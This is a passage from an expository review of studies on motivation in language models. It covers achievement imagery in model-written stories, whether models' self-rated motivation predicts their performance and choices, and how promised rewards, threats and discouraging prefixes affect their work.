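A study of achievement imagery in models would need many pictures and several versions of the instructions. In Dzega and colleagues' study, the wording of the instructions significantly affected two of the eight dimensions on average, and as many as five for some models. Some of the pictures should be new, because a model's training data may include descriptions of the well-known ones. The stories should also be of similar length, so that the result doesn't depend on the length correction.

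The study should have people write stories about the same pictures under the same instructions as the models, because a score of 8 images per 1,000 words can't be called high or low without a comparison. It should also include base models, which have had no post-training. If a base model and the assistant made from it have the same score, the imagery probably comes from the general training text. If the assistant scores much higher, post-training has changed something, though perhaps only the kind of story it tends to write. Neither of the two studies included base models. Kundu and Goswami had planned such a comparison but couldn't afford it.

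Most importantly, the researchers should write down in advance which behaviour the scores should predict. Otherwise, they can test twenty tasks and report only the one that fits. They should also choose the task carefully, because the achievement motive in people predicts some kinds of behaviour better than others. Schultheiss and Pang describe an experiment in which people with high story scores did better on a test of sustained attention but were no more likely to choose to continue it. A comparable prediction for language models would be that those with higher scores make fewer careless errors in long, dull tasks than other models of equal ability.

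The small number of models is also a problem. With 15 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even before allowing for the overlap in their training.

### Atkinson's model of task choice

A researcher could also skip the stories and look at which tasks a model chooses. In 1957, Atkinson proposed a formula for how strongly a task attracts someone who wants to succeed:

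tendency = motive × P × (1 − P)

P is the person's own estimate of the chance of success, and 1 − P is the value of succeeding, since people take more pride in a difficult success than in an easy one. The tendency is weak for very hard tasks, because success is unlikely, and for very easy ones, because success brings little pride. With a motive of strength 10, the tendency is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 when P is 0.1, 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 when P is 0.5, and 0.9 again when P is 0.9.

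Doubling the motive to 20 gives 1.8, 5.0 and 1.8. The peak stays at 0.5, but the preference for the medium task over the other two grows from 1.6 to 3.2. A strong need for achievement should therefore produce a stronger preference for medium difficulty. Atkinson also included fear of failure, which has the same formula with a minus sign. If that fear outweighs the hope of success, the curve turns upside down and the person prefers nearly certain or nearly impossible tasks.

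Researchers could measure a model's success rate on each of many problems by running it a hundred times per problem. They could then describe the problems and let it choose one, with no reward for success. They would also have to ask the model to estimate its chance of success on each problem, because Atkinson's P is the believed probability of success. If the model can't tell which problems are easy for it and which are hard, its choices won't show a preference for either.

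A peak at 0.5 would rule out some simple explanations. A preference for correct answers alone would lead a model to choose the easiest problem, and a preference for the biggest challenge would lead it to choose the hardest. However, P × (1 − P) is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. A model that chose problems to learn as much as possible about its abilities could therefore show the same peak without any concern for excellence. The model's training data might also have included advice to pick moderately challenging tasks, or the model might tend to choose the middle option from any list. Researchers can check for a middle-option tendency by offering problems with success rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, since Atkinson's formula predicts that the model will choose the hardest.

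The peak also wouldn't measure how hard the model tries once it has chosen. If only one model took part, the researchers couldn't call its motive strong or weak, because the formula has no natural unit.

### Training text, genre and style

The main objection to the story method is that achievement imagery in a model's stories may have nothing to do with motivation. Models learn from text full of inventors, athletes and underdogs, so they will write about them too. Genre also affects the score. The one full story that Kundu and Goswami print, by GPT-4o, is a thriller about two sisters who secretly follow their father to a cove. Nothing in it meets Winter's rule for achievement, which is normal for the genre. If GPT-4o had written about a piano competition, it would have scored several points without being any more ambitious. Developers also train assistants to be encouraging, so the characters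 they write may work hard and succeed because that makes a pleasant story.

People's stories also draw on the books they have read and the culture they grew up in, but psychologists still use the scores because differences between people are fairly stable and predict behaviour. If differences between models were also stable and predicted which models check their work most carefully, the score would be useful wherever the imagery came from.

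This reply is reasonable, but so far nobody has shown that the scores predict anything in models. Researchers could test stability more easily, by asking the same models for thrillers, romances and school stories and checking whether the models that use the most achievement imagery in one genre also use the most in the others. A consistent ranking could still reflect a writing habit that has no influence outside fiction, as when a crime novelist writes about murder in every book.

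Even if a model's achievement score predicts how it works, it might stop doing so after further training. The same post-training could teach a model both to write about determined characters and to check its work, so the two would go together without either causing the other. A developer who later trained the model to write gloomier fiction could then lower its score without making its work less careful. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model to write more or less achievement imagery and comparing how they work on unrelated tasks. If the copies worked equally well, the score could still help to compare models that had ordinary training, but it wouldn't measure anything that drives their behaviour.

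## Do a model's ratings of its own motivation predict what it does?

Researchers can ask a model how motivated it is to do a task and then have it do the task. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) did this with about 1,300 tasks in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. The models' ratings were only weakly linked to their behaviour, and much of that link could come from tasks the models were unable or not allowed to do. Nahum and colleagues nevertheless conclude that motivation is "a coherent organizing construct for LLM behavior", meaning that a model's reports, choices, effort and performance fit together much as they do in people.

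### How the study worked

The researchers put together 264 tasks with 1,305 sub-tasks, such as writing a mystery story about a missing painting or a Python program that solves a quadratic equation. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These models date from 2024 or early 2025 and were already old when the study appeared in March 2026.

For each sub-task, the model first explained briefly how motivated it was and gave a rating from 1 to 100. In a new conversation, it did the sub-task, with a limit of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With its answer still in view, it then rated how motivated it had been and how motivated it would be to do something similar. In another conversation, it rated five aspects of its motivation before giving an overall rating. The five aspects were interest, challenge, mastery (confidence that it could complete the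 task), fear of doing it badly, and value.

GPT-4o graded every answer from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including quality, completeness, creativity and effort, and the average was the performance score. The researchers also counted the tokens in each answer as a rough measure of effort. In a separate experiment, the models chose between the two tasks in each of 1,500 random pairs. 162 people also judged how motivating some of the tasks would be.

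### What goes into a rating

The ratings were reliable. When a model rated the same task twice, the two ratings correlated at 0.88 on average and typically differed by about 5 points, although the difference was 16 for Llama 3.1. The models tended to rate programming tasks high and repetitive tasks, such as counting from 1 to 1 billion, low, even though training to be helpful might have led them to rate everything high. The category of a task explained 68% of the variance in ratings, so a model could produce ratings this stable just by learning to rate coding high and repetitive work low.

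Nahum and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together. Interest, challenge and value formed a "want" factor, while mastery and low fear formed an "able" factor. These factors resemble motivation and ability, but they correlated at 0.66, so they share 44% of their variance. The first component explained 76% of the variation in the five ratings, and the second explained 15%. A common rule keeps a component only if it explains more than a single rating's share of the variation, which is 20% with five. By that rule, the pooled data have one component, although the researchers report that the second component passed for most individual models.

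The model also wrote all six ratings in one reply, with overall motivation last, so it could keep each rating consistent with the earlier ones. A person who had just rated a job as interesting, challenging and valuable would also find it odd to say they didn't want to do it. Interest correlated at 0.92 with challenge and at 0.93 with overall motivation, which suggests that the model barely distinguished between the three.

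### How much the ratings predict

Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance that the two measures share. The table lists this proportion for GPT-4o's grades and for answer length.

| Measure | Correlation with rating before the task | Variance explained | Correlation with rating after the task | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 0.33 | 11% | 0.41 | 17% |
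| Completeness | 0.37 | 14% | 0.45 | 20% |
| Effort | 0.31 | 10% | 0.44 | 19% |
| Consistency | 0.13 | 2% | 0.17 | 3% |
| Length in tokens | 0.18 | 3% | 0.30 | 9% |

Nahum and colleagues describe the link with performance and effort as strong, but the rating before the task explains only 11% of the variance in performance. They also point out that studies of people find correlations of a similar size. However, those studies usually compare people doing the same task, where differences in motivation may help explain who does better. This study compares tasks, which may also differ in difficulty. A student may get better marks in history than in physics, for example, simply because he finds physics harder.

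Ratings given after the task correlate more strongly with performance, but they aren't predictions. The model had its own answer in context and was prompted to base its rating on that answer, so it may have inferred its motivation from what it had written.

Asking for ratings and giving the task in the same conversation can itself create a correlation between them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models about their intentions for specific tasks, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, intentions and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, honesty and going along with other people's opinions. In separate conversations, the correlation held for honesty but fell sharply for going along with others. So a model may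 act on its stated intentions only because it can read them earlier in the conversation. The ratings before the task don't have this problem, because the models gave them in a separate conversation, so 0.33 is a better estimate than 0.41.

The outcome measures have problems too. GPT-4o graded effort from the text of an answer alone, and its instructions reserved the top grade for exceptionally detailed and thorough answers. Its effort grades correlated at 0.81 with its quality grades, so they add little separate information about how hard a model tried. Answer length also depends on what the task requires, since a haiku is short regardless of the writer's motivation.

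GPT-4o was also one of the five models in the study, so it graded its own answers. Contreras's *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives a reason to check model grades against people's. Contreras compared 25 models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their answers by 151 people and three language models. The self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the people's ratings. For responsiveness, roughly how well an assistant adapts and engages, the correlation was 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the people's.

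This was one of five traits, and the difference was only just significant, so it may not replicate. If it does, models that describe themselves as good assistants might also write answers that other models rate higher but people rate the same. Having people grade a few hundred of the answers in the motivation study would show whether the correlation of 0.33 depends on the judge.

### Could feasibility explain the link?

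A more serious objection concerns the choice of tasks. The set includes 169 sub-tasks with physical actions that a language model can't perform, 70 that it should refuse on ethical or legal grounds, and 83 that are repetitive or exhaustive. Some sub-tasks belong to more than one category, so the three categories together make up between 13% and 25% of the set. Nahum and colleagues included them on purpose, because existing task sets rarely test the limits of what models can do.

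Counting to 1 billion shows how such a task could produce the correlation. The model gives it a low rating. When it has to do the task anyway, it either explains that it can't or counts until it reaches the 1,000-token limit. A strict judge then gives the answer a low grade for completeness, even though the model may have tried as hard as on any other task.

A made-up example shows that infeasible tasks alone could produce a correlation as high as the study's 0.33. Suppose that 20 out of 100 tasks are infeasible, and that on average the model rates them 40 points lower than the others and the judge grades them 1.5 points lower. Within each group, the ratings have a standard deviation of 15, the grades have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The correlation across all 100 tasks is still 0.38.

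Several results suggest that feasibility affected the ratings. The words most typical of the models' explanations for very low ratings include "capable", "physical", "illegal" and "unethical", alongside "tedious". Overall motivation also correlated at 0.78 with mastery, the model's confidence that it could complete a task, so mastery accounts for 61% of the variance in overall motivation ratings. Even among feasible tasks, ratings could reflect difficulty, since "straightforward" is one of the words typical of explanations for high and very high ratings.

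Feasibility can't fully explain the ratings, since the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do. Motivation can also reasonably depend on expected success, as it does in Atkinson's formula. But feasibility affects the grade directly, so a correlation between ratings and grades can't show that motivation made a difference. The rating might be a forecast of success, which would be useful but is closer to self-efficacy than to motivation.

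Neither the main analysis nor the appendices control for feasibility. The researchers have published their data and code, so others could recalculate the correlations without the physical, prohibited and exhaustive tasks, or compare tasks that the model was equally confident about. If the correlation stayed near 0.33, the objection would be much weaker. If it fell to near zero, the ratings would mostly reflect which tasks a model can do and is allowed to do.

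### Which task the models chose

The choice experiment avoids the problem of grading. The model had to choose one of two tasks and do it. On average, models rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the rejected one, with gaps ranging from 8 points for GPT-4o Mini to 16 for Gemini. The ratings came from separate conversations, so the models couldn't simply repeat an earlier answer. When a model's choice varied across repeated trials, its ratings of the two tasks didn't differ significantly, as expected if the ratings reflect a preference.

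The strength of the link varied by model. In the researchers' regressions, a 10-point lead in rating roughly tripled the odds that GPT-4o would choose a task, but raised them by only about a fifth for Llama 3.1. Averaged over the models, the chosen task had the higher rating in 57.6% of pairs. Ties may partly account for this low figure, because pairs with equal ratings can't count towards it.

Feasibility could also explain some of the agreement between ratings and choices. If the infeasible and exhaustive tasks make up 13% to 25% of the set, between 23% and 37% of random pairs should contain exactly one of them. A model that prefers a poem to an illegal request will choose the poem, and it will probably have rated the poem higher too.

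The models also had to pick one of the two tasks, even if they had no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) criticises this format for mixing genuine preferences with other influences. Adding a "no preference" option would show how many choices were arbitrary.

In this experiment, the software stopped the models just before they would have started the tasks they chose, and the researchers recorded only the choice and a one-sentence reason. Nothing available to the models indicated that this would happen, so the choice is better evidence than an answer to a hypothetical question. But it shows only the direction of behaviour, not whether a model would work harder or persist longer on a task it had chosen.

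### What people expected

In the human part of the study, each participant rated 15 tasks from a set of 60. Some rated how motivated a typical person would be, assuming the person could do the task, and the others rated how motivated an AI system would be. The models' own ratings correlated at 0.47 with what participants expected of people (22% of the variance) and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI (15%). The two sets of expectations didn't correlate significantly with each other (−0.13), and together they explained 43% of the variance in the models' ratings.

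One possible explanation is that a model's rating combines how appealing people find a task with how well the task suits an AI. Participants who judged people were told to assume that the person was capable, so the first correlation probably reflects more than feasibility. Participants who judged AI systems were not told this, and may have thought mainly about what an AI can do. The animal shelter task only partly fits this explanation, because the models rated it highly even though participants expected only people, not AI, to be keen on it.

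The researchers selected six tasks from each tenth of the rating scale, although the models' average rating was about 75. This gave tasks with very low ratings more weight than they would have in a random sample, and probably made the correlations higher. Participants predicted what would motivate a typical person rather than rating their own motivation. Models could match these predictions if their training text describes which tasks people enjoy.

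### Behaving as if motivated

Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave "as if" they have motivation. They look only at what models report and do, and don't claim that models have motivation as an internal state or experience anything. This functional reading is like saying that a thermostat behaves as if it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, which is useful because it predicts almost exactly when the heating will come on. The models' ratings predict their choices moderately well and their performance only weakly. A simpler description, that models give higher ratings to tasks they can do, might predict both about as well.

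The researchers sometimes depart from the functional reading and call motivation "an underlying mechanism that influences model choices and outputs", a causal claim that correlations across tasks can't support. The study does include experiments that add promises, threats or discouragement to the prompt, but framings meant to motivate the models raised their ratings much more consistently than their performance.

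The researchers acknowledge that their tasks may not represent everything models do, that the results may not extend to other languages or future models, and that GPT-4o's grades may be imprecise. Imprecise grades would make the correlation with performance look weaker than it is. This could partly offset the effect of the infeasible tasks, but nobody has measured either effect.

### Preferences when the task stays the same

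No direct replication of the study seems to have appeared since March 2026. However, two other 2026 studies avoid the feasibility problem by keeping the task the same and changing only who or what benefits from it.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested five unnamed advanced models. They asked each model which of two donation recipients it preferred, for all 2,556 pairs of 72 recipients. They then ranked the recipients from each model's choices and compared that ranking with one the model gave directly for 36 of them. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, so the preferences were consistent.

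The models' preferences also predicted their advice. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the models' recommendations correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with their preferences. The preference and advice questions are very similar, though, and the prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own view. All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

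The results for performance were much weaker. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages after being told that a correct answer would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relation. In one of the first two, accuracy correlated with preference at 0.64 but rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The correlation was high despite this tiny difference because it measures how consistently accuracy rose with preference, not how much. Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on longer tasks that required the models to use tools, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

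Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, chose tasks where quality can vary more. Seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's text won. The researchers had already ranked such outcomes for each model based on its choices. These rankings predicted an average of 94% of the choices set aside for testing.

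Three language models then compared pairs of texts without seeing the promised outcomes. They preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome in 51.2% of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges preferred texts written with an added instruction to try hard 76.8% of the time, so the writing models were able to write better texts. Outcomes that the researchers had picked as harmful lowered the quality of the texts, so the writing models weren't simply ignoring the promised outcomes.

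Neither study asked the models how motivated they were to do the task itself, so the results don't contradict those of Nahum and colleagues. A translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both, but do worse work on texts that bore her. To test the ratings in the same way, researchers would need tasks that a model normally does equally well but rates differently, and that leave room for its work to get better or worse.

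Slama and colleagues suggest two reasons why preferences might have so little effect on performance. Training models to be helpful may lead them to do their best whoever benefits, or the preferences may be associations from the training data that produce consistent rankings but hardly influence anything else. If helpfulness training is the reason, preferences could have a larger effect in models with less of it, and the researchers propose comparing models with different amounts to test this.

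## Do promised rewards, threats and encouragement change how hard a model works?

Motivational framing adds promises, threats, encouragement or discouragement to a prompt without changing the task. In the largest experiment on framing, discouraging text reliably made answers shorter and worse. Promises, threats and praise usually raised models' self-reported motivation but rarely improved their work. It's harder to tell whether such text changes something like motivation or the model just infers from it how much work the user wants.

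### What an incentive needs

Deci paid participants the dollar he had promised for each puzzle. Incentive experiments with people depend on keeping such promises. Participants have to want the money, believe they will receive it if they do well, and be able to do better by trying harder. They also have to find trying harder burdensome, or they would do it without pay. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) points out that economists measure effort with tasks such as counting the zeros in a table because people find the work burdensome.

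A promise in a prompt meets few of these conditions. A researcher who offers a model $1,000 doesn't pay it, and the model couldn't spend the money. The model might process the offer as true, as fiction, or as a sign that the user cares about the answer, and its output alone doesn't show which. Counting zeros also doesn't obviously bore or tire the model.

The reward that developers use to train models is different from a reward promised in a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers, and the training process adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody offers the model the score as payment. Similarly, a breeder who breeds only the friendliest dogs gets friendlier puppies without giving any of them a treat. Training may affect how a model responds to the word "reward" in a prompt, but the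 promise itself doesn't change any weights.

### Ten prefixes and their effects

After collecting the ratings described above, Nahum and colleagues put ten prefixes in front of their tasks and compared the results with those from the same tasks without a prefix. The money prefix was "Successfully completing this task will earn you a $1000 reward". Other prefixes contained threats of punishment or loss of money, encouragement, or appeals to guilt, competition, purpose or legacy. Two were meant to discourage the model. One described the task as meaningless, and the other, called futility, described it as probably too difficult and added that "there is no point in trying hard".

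The table shows averages over the five models. GPT-4o again graded performance and effort from 1 to 7.

| Prefix | Motivation rating before the task | Performance | Effort | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 | 5.56 | 541 |
| Loss of money | 91.3 | 5.18 | 5.43 | 569 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 4.96 | 411 |
| Purpose | 85.1 | 5.34 | 5.54 | 549 |
| Competition | 84.2 | 5.39 | 5.58 | 534 |
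| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.34 | 5.58 | 521 |
| Money | 82.4 | 5.22 | 5.42 | 523 |
| Guilt | 82.3 | 5.33 | 5.54 | 524 |
| Legacy | 79.2 | 5.15 | 5.20 | 412 |
| Futility | 68.1 | 5.16 | 5.38 | 465 |
| Meaninglessness | 55.5 | 5.00 | 5.08 | 381 |

All eight motivating prefixes raised the average rating, but none raised average performance. The threat of punishment raised ratings by 12 points but led to the lowest performance grade in the table, even lower than when the models read that the task was meaningless. Llama 3.1's rating rose from 68 to 85, while its performance grade fell from 5.3 to 3.8 and its answers became 42% shorter. A threat might make a model more cautious and lead it to hedge or leave things out, but we can't tell from the averages whether this happened.

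Nahum and colleagues warn that averages across models hide differences between them, but the motivating prefixes rarely improved performance in individual models either. In 40 comparisons with the neutral condition (eight prefixes for each of five models), performance fell significantly in 28 and rose significantly in only one, when the competition prefix raised Gemini's grade by 0.07 points. Effort grades rose significantly in five of the 40, four of them for Gemini.

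The researchers also report that threatening to take money away had stronger effects than promising it, for every model except Llama. They compare this with loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. The pattern holds for effort grades, but Gemini performed slightly worse with the threatened loss than with the promised gain, and for the other three models the threat lowered performance less than the promise did. GPT-4o scored 5.48 with the promise, 5.64 with the threat and 5.77 with neither. The threatened loss also made answers between 4% and 17% longer in all models but Llama, without improving performance overall.

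Discouragement had the most consistent effects. Both discouraging prefixes lowered performance and effort and shortened answers in all five models. On average, the meaninglessness prefix made answers 30% shorter and the futility prefix 14% shorter. However, motivation ratings didn't always change in line with the work. With the futility prefix, GPT-4o rated its motivation 4 points higher than without it, although its answers got shorter and worse.

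The experiment did not test a prefix of similar length with no motivational content, such as a remark about where the task came from. Some of the decline might therefore come from putting any unrelated sentence before a task. That would help explain why performance fell so often with prefixes as different as praise and guilt.

### Choosing the paid task

The framings had much larger effects on which task the models chose. Nahum and colleagues attached the money, punishment or futility text to one of the two tasks in a pair. Without the text, the models chose that task half of the time. They chose it 81% of the time with a promise of money, 62% with a threat of punishment and 12.5% with a statement that it was futile. The models differed widely. With the threat, for example, Llama chose the task 79% of the time and GPT-4o 43%.

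These results are the best evidence in the study that framing affects something like motivation, because the model actually chose between tasks rather than just reporting a preference. But the model can also infer from an offer of money for one task that the user wants that task done, and could choose it for that reason whether or not it cares about the money. Similarly, a model that has just read that one task is probably too difficult for it has a good reason to choose the other, however motivated it is.

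Llama's results differed widely between measures. The promise of money raised its motivation rating by only 1.5 points, but it chose the paid task 88% of the time. When it had to do tasks for promised money, its performance grade fell from 5.3 to 5.0.

### Tips, praise and criticism

Users were offering models money before researchers studied the practice. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested a claim from social media that promising a tip improves answers. Its experiments on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 added to the prompt either a promise of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000, or a remark that the user wouldn't tip. Varying the amount is useful because a larger reward should have a larger effect if the model responds to its value.

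Belotti and colleagues tested the effect of promised pay on 23 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models did eight tasks from experimental economics, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Some prompts promised pay for each correct answer, some asked the model to behave like a human participant, and some did both. None of these prompts changed the results significantly.

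The test could miss small effects. Each model did each task 20 times per condition, for a total of 160 answers per condition, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of more than 10 percentage points. Pooling all the models gives 3,680 answers per condition, enough to detect a difference of a few points. Some of the tasks were also poorly suited to measuring effort. Average accuracy was at least 90% on four of them, which left little room to improve. Accuracy was much lower on Sudoku (25%) and counting zeros (27%), but the models may have failed at those because they couldn't read the grid or count reliably, which trying harder might not fix.

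Early results for emotional appeals were more promising. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) reported that adding emotional sentences to prompts significantly improved performance. On one set of tasks, the best sentence outperformed the worst by about 6%. However, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional prefixes usually change average accuracy only slightly, and that the effect varies by task, model and emotion.

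Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, tested whether encouraging, provocative and critical prompts change a model's self-efficacy as well as its accuracy. They wrote 18 short prompts across the three tones. For example, an encouraging prompt says that a correct answer is much appreciated, a provocative one demands to see the right answer, and a critical one warns that the user will be angry about more mistakes. They tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, all now old models, on 23 tasks.

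Encouragement raised GPT-3.5's self-efficacy score and criticism lowered it, but accuracy rose on average with both. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on nine difficult reasoning tasks. The last column excludes the task of tracking seven objects as people swap them.

| Added prompts | Accuracy on all nine tasks | Accuracy without the tracking task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 61.1% |
| Encouraging | 60.0% | 63.3% |
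| Provocative | 58.4% | 60.6% |
| Critical | 58.5% | 61.3% |

Without the tracking task, the benefit of criticism almost disappears and provocation slightly lowers performance, while encouragement still adds about two points. Again, no condition added a neutral sentence, so it's unclear whether the encouragement itself caused the gain or any added sentence would have.

Chen and colleagues also report that the prompts help most with tasks of medium difficulty, a pattern they compare with human learning. For LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, this finding is based on four medium tasks each, but GPT-3.5 improved most on the hardest tasks. In their examples of critical prompts, GPT-3.5 analysed a difficult problem but never gave a final answer. They interpret this as avoidance, like that of a person who fears making a mistake. The model could also be continuing the text as a criticised person would, and the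 examples don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Offering a model what it prefers

Money may have a weak effect because models don't value it. In the writing competition described earlier, Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by offering outcomes from each model's own ranking, but models didn't write better texts for outcomes they ranked higher. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the outcome offered, one from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome about half the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so a small effect remains possible.

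The size of the reward didn't matter either. Judges were no more likely to prefer the text written for the better outcome when the two outcomes were further apart in the model's ranking. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better texts than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. On a set of programming problems, the success rate was 57.7% with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a dispreferred one and 57.3% with none.

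More than half of the comparisons between texts ended in a tie, and the interval above excludes them. The judges could apparently still recognise better work, because they usually preferred texts written with an added instruction to try hard. Both prompts in that test promised funding for a children's hospital and differed only in the instruction. It made incident reports 66 words longer on average and essays 17 words longer, whereas preferred outcomes changed the length of essays by less than one word. Part of the improvement may be due to length, since the judges tended to favour longer texts, but translations also became more fluent.

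Calling the model a "world-class" writer or translator, rather than a "skilled" one, sets a standard without offering the model anything. This had a smaller effect, with judges preferring the "world-class" texts 61% of the time.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in economic games. Models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard one-off choices than in strategic games. In both studies, a consistent pattern of choices in one setting did not predict behaviour in another.

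The best evidence that a promised consequence can affect the quality of a model's work comes from tests in which success would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman found that judges preferred texts written under this condition to texts written with no outcome at stake only 40.5% of the time, and only 30% of the time for grant proposal summaries, even though nobody had asked the models for worse work. But they picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. They removed outright refusals, but the remaining texts may still reflect a milder form of refusal.

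### Incentive or instruction?

The effects of discouragement have two possible explanations. The prefix may weaken whatever normally drives the model's effort, as learning that nobody will read a report would discourage the employee writing it. Or the prefix may act as an instruction, as when an employee whose boss says "don't spend long on this" writes a shorter report without losing interest in the job. "There is no point in trying hard" could likewise imply that the user wants less effort, and developers train assistants to do what users seem to want.

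Nahum and colleagues argue that, because the prefixes contain nothing specific to the task, their effects come from motivational framing. The experiment shows that adding the text caused the change. But an instruction like "write no more than 50 words" isn't specific to a task either, and it would shorten most answers without affecting motivation.

The instruction reading fits more of the results. It explains why discouraging models and urging them to do their best have fairly consistent effects, while promised money and preferred outcomes have little, because only the first two indicate how much work to do. It also explains why GPT-4o could report more motivation but do less work after reading the futility prefix. Neither reading explains well why the threat of punishment made the work worse, since the threat implies that the user wants good work and it also raised reported motivation.

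A defender of the motivation reading could reply that words affect people in a similar way, by changing what they believe about the value of their work. If a model's strongest tendency is to do what the user wants, then text that changes what the user seems to want might count as changing the model's motivation. This is a reasonable use of the word, but the two readings then predict the same behaviour. The motivation reading adds something only if it predicts an effect that an instruction wouldn't have.

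Models don't follow every instruction reliably, though. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models, including GPT-5, make medical diagnoses and told them how bad a missed illness was compared with a false alarm. All the models struggled to make decisions that reflected this. So if promised rewards have no effect on a model, it may be indifferent to them, or it may fail to turn a stated payoff into different behaviour.

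### A control that would separate them

The futility prefix combines a claim about the task with advice about how hard to try, and an experiment could vary the two separately. For example, an experimenter could ask a model to find the errors in a table of 300 invoices and list their row numbers. The answer is short however hard the model tries, so a request for less text can't explain a worse result. Both versions of the prompt would ask the model to check every row, but one would add that nobody will use the result, and the other would add an equally long, irrelevant sentence, such as one stating the month the invoices come from.

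If the model is less motivated when its work has no use, it should miss more errors when the prompt says "nobody will use the result". If it only follows instructions, it should miss about as many errors with either prompt, because both ask it to check every row. Without that request, the model might infer that a quick look is enough when nobody will use the result. The table should also contain errors that the model can find but sometimes misses, since otherwise extra effort couldn't make a difference.

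Promised rewards need a similar comparison. One prompt could promise the model $1,000 if the list is correct, and another could promise $1,000 regardless of what it writes. Only the first gives a reason to work harder. If both improve the work equally, the mention of money probably acts as a sign that the task is important.

None of this solves the problem that nobody gives the model the promised reward. Researchers could offer something they can deliver within one conversation, such as letting the model choose its next task, then keep the promise in some runs and break it in others. If the model works for the reward, a broken promise should weaken the effect of later ones. But the model could show the same pattern by imitating how people react to broken promises, which its training text describes many times. The experiment also needs a task that the model would choose even if nobody asked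 for it.

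## Does a model prefer some activities when nothing is required or offered?

It is hard to find out what a model would do unasked, because it only runs when it gets a prompt. Three studies have come close by letting models choose questions to read on a simulated website, set their own goals in a potion-brewing game, or do whatever they wanted for several rounds. Most of the models had clear favourites, but one model's favourite was just the first item on the list, and some prompts demanded more than the researchers intended.

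### Intrinsic motivation without enjoyment

Psychologists define intrinsic motivation by the satisfaction an activity brings, but nobody knows how to check a language model for satisfaction. Under a functional definition, which considers only behaviour, a model is intrinsically motivated to write poems if it keeps choosing to write them when the prompt doesn't ask for poems and no reward depends on them. The model should make the same choice when the wording or the order of the options changes. The evidence would be stronger if the model also accepted a drawback to write poems, such as having to do a tedious task first.

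*The Missing Drive*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies a functional account to creative work. It starts from Teresa Amabile's theory that creativity requires skill in the field, creative ways of thinking and intrinsic motivation for the task. The paper then looks for mechanisms that could do the job of the third in a language model, and proposes five:

- Creative intent, from a persona or an instruction in the prompt.
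- Persistence, from structured creativity methods.
- Social motivation, from several models deliberating together.
- Intrinsic reward signals, from training objectives that favour creativity.
- Freedom from extrinsic constraint. The paper argues that training on human feedback acts like the outside pressure that, in Amabile's theory, suppresses creativity.

The paper reports experimental evidence for three of these. However, intrinsic motivation is supposed to explain why people start writing without being told to, whereas a persona prompt tells the model to write. Making a bored pupil brainstorm for an hour may improve his story without making him more interested in writing. Similarly, the first three mechanisms could improve a model's output without giving it a preference for creative work. The fifth implies that a base model should be more creative than the assistant made from it, but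 base models also tend to write less predictably, and they could look original for that reason instead.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) accept that current agents (systems in which a language model uses tools and acts over several steps) can produce creative things, but conclude that they lack intrinsic motivation. They argue that agents work only on external inputs and can't refuse to respond, whereas an intrinsically motivated person does something willingly and experiences the action as their own. They connect this difference to agents' lack of consciousness. If experience is part of the definition, no choice experiment can show that a model has intrinsic motivation, however consistent its choices are.

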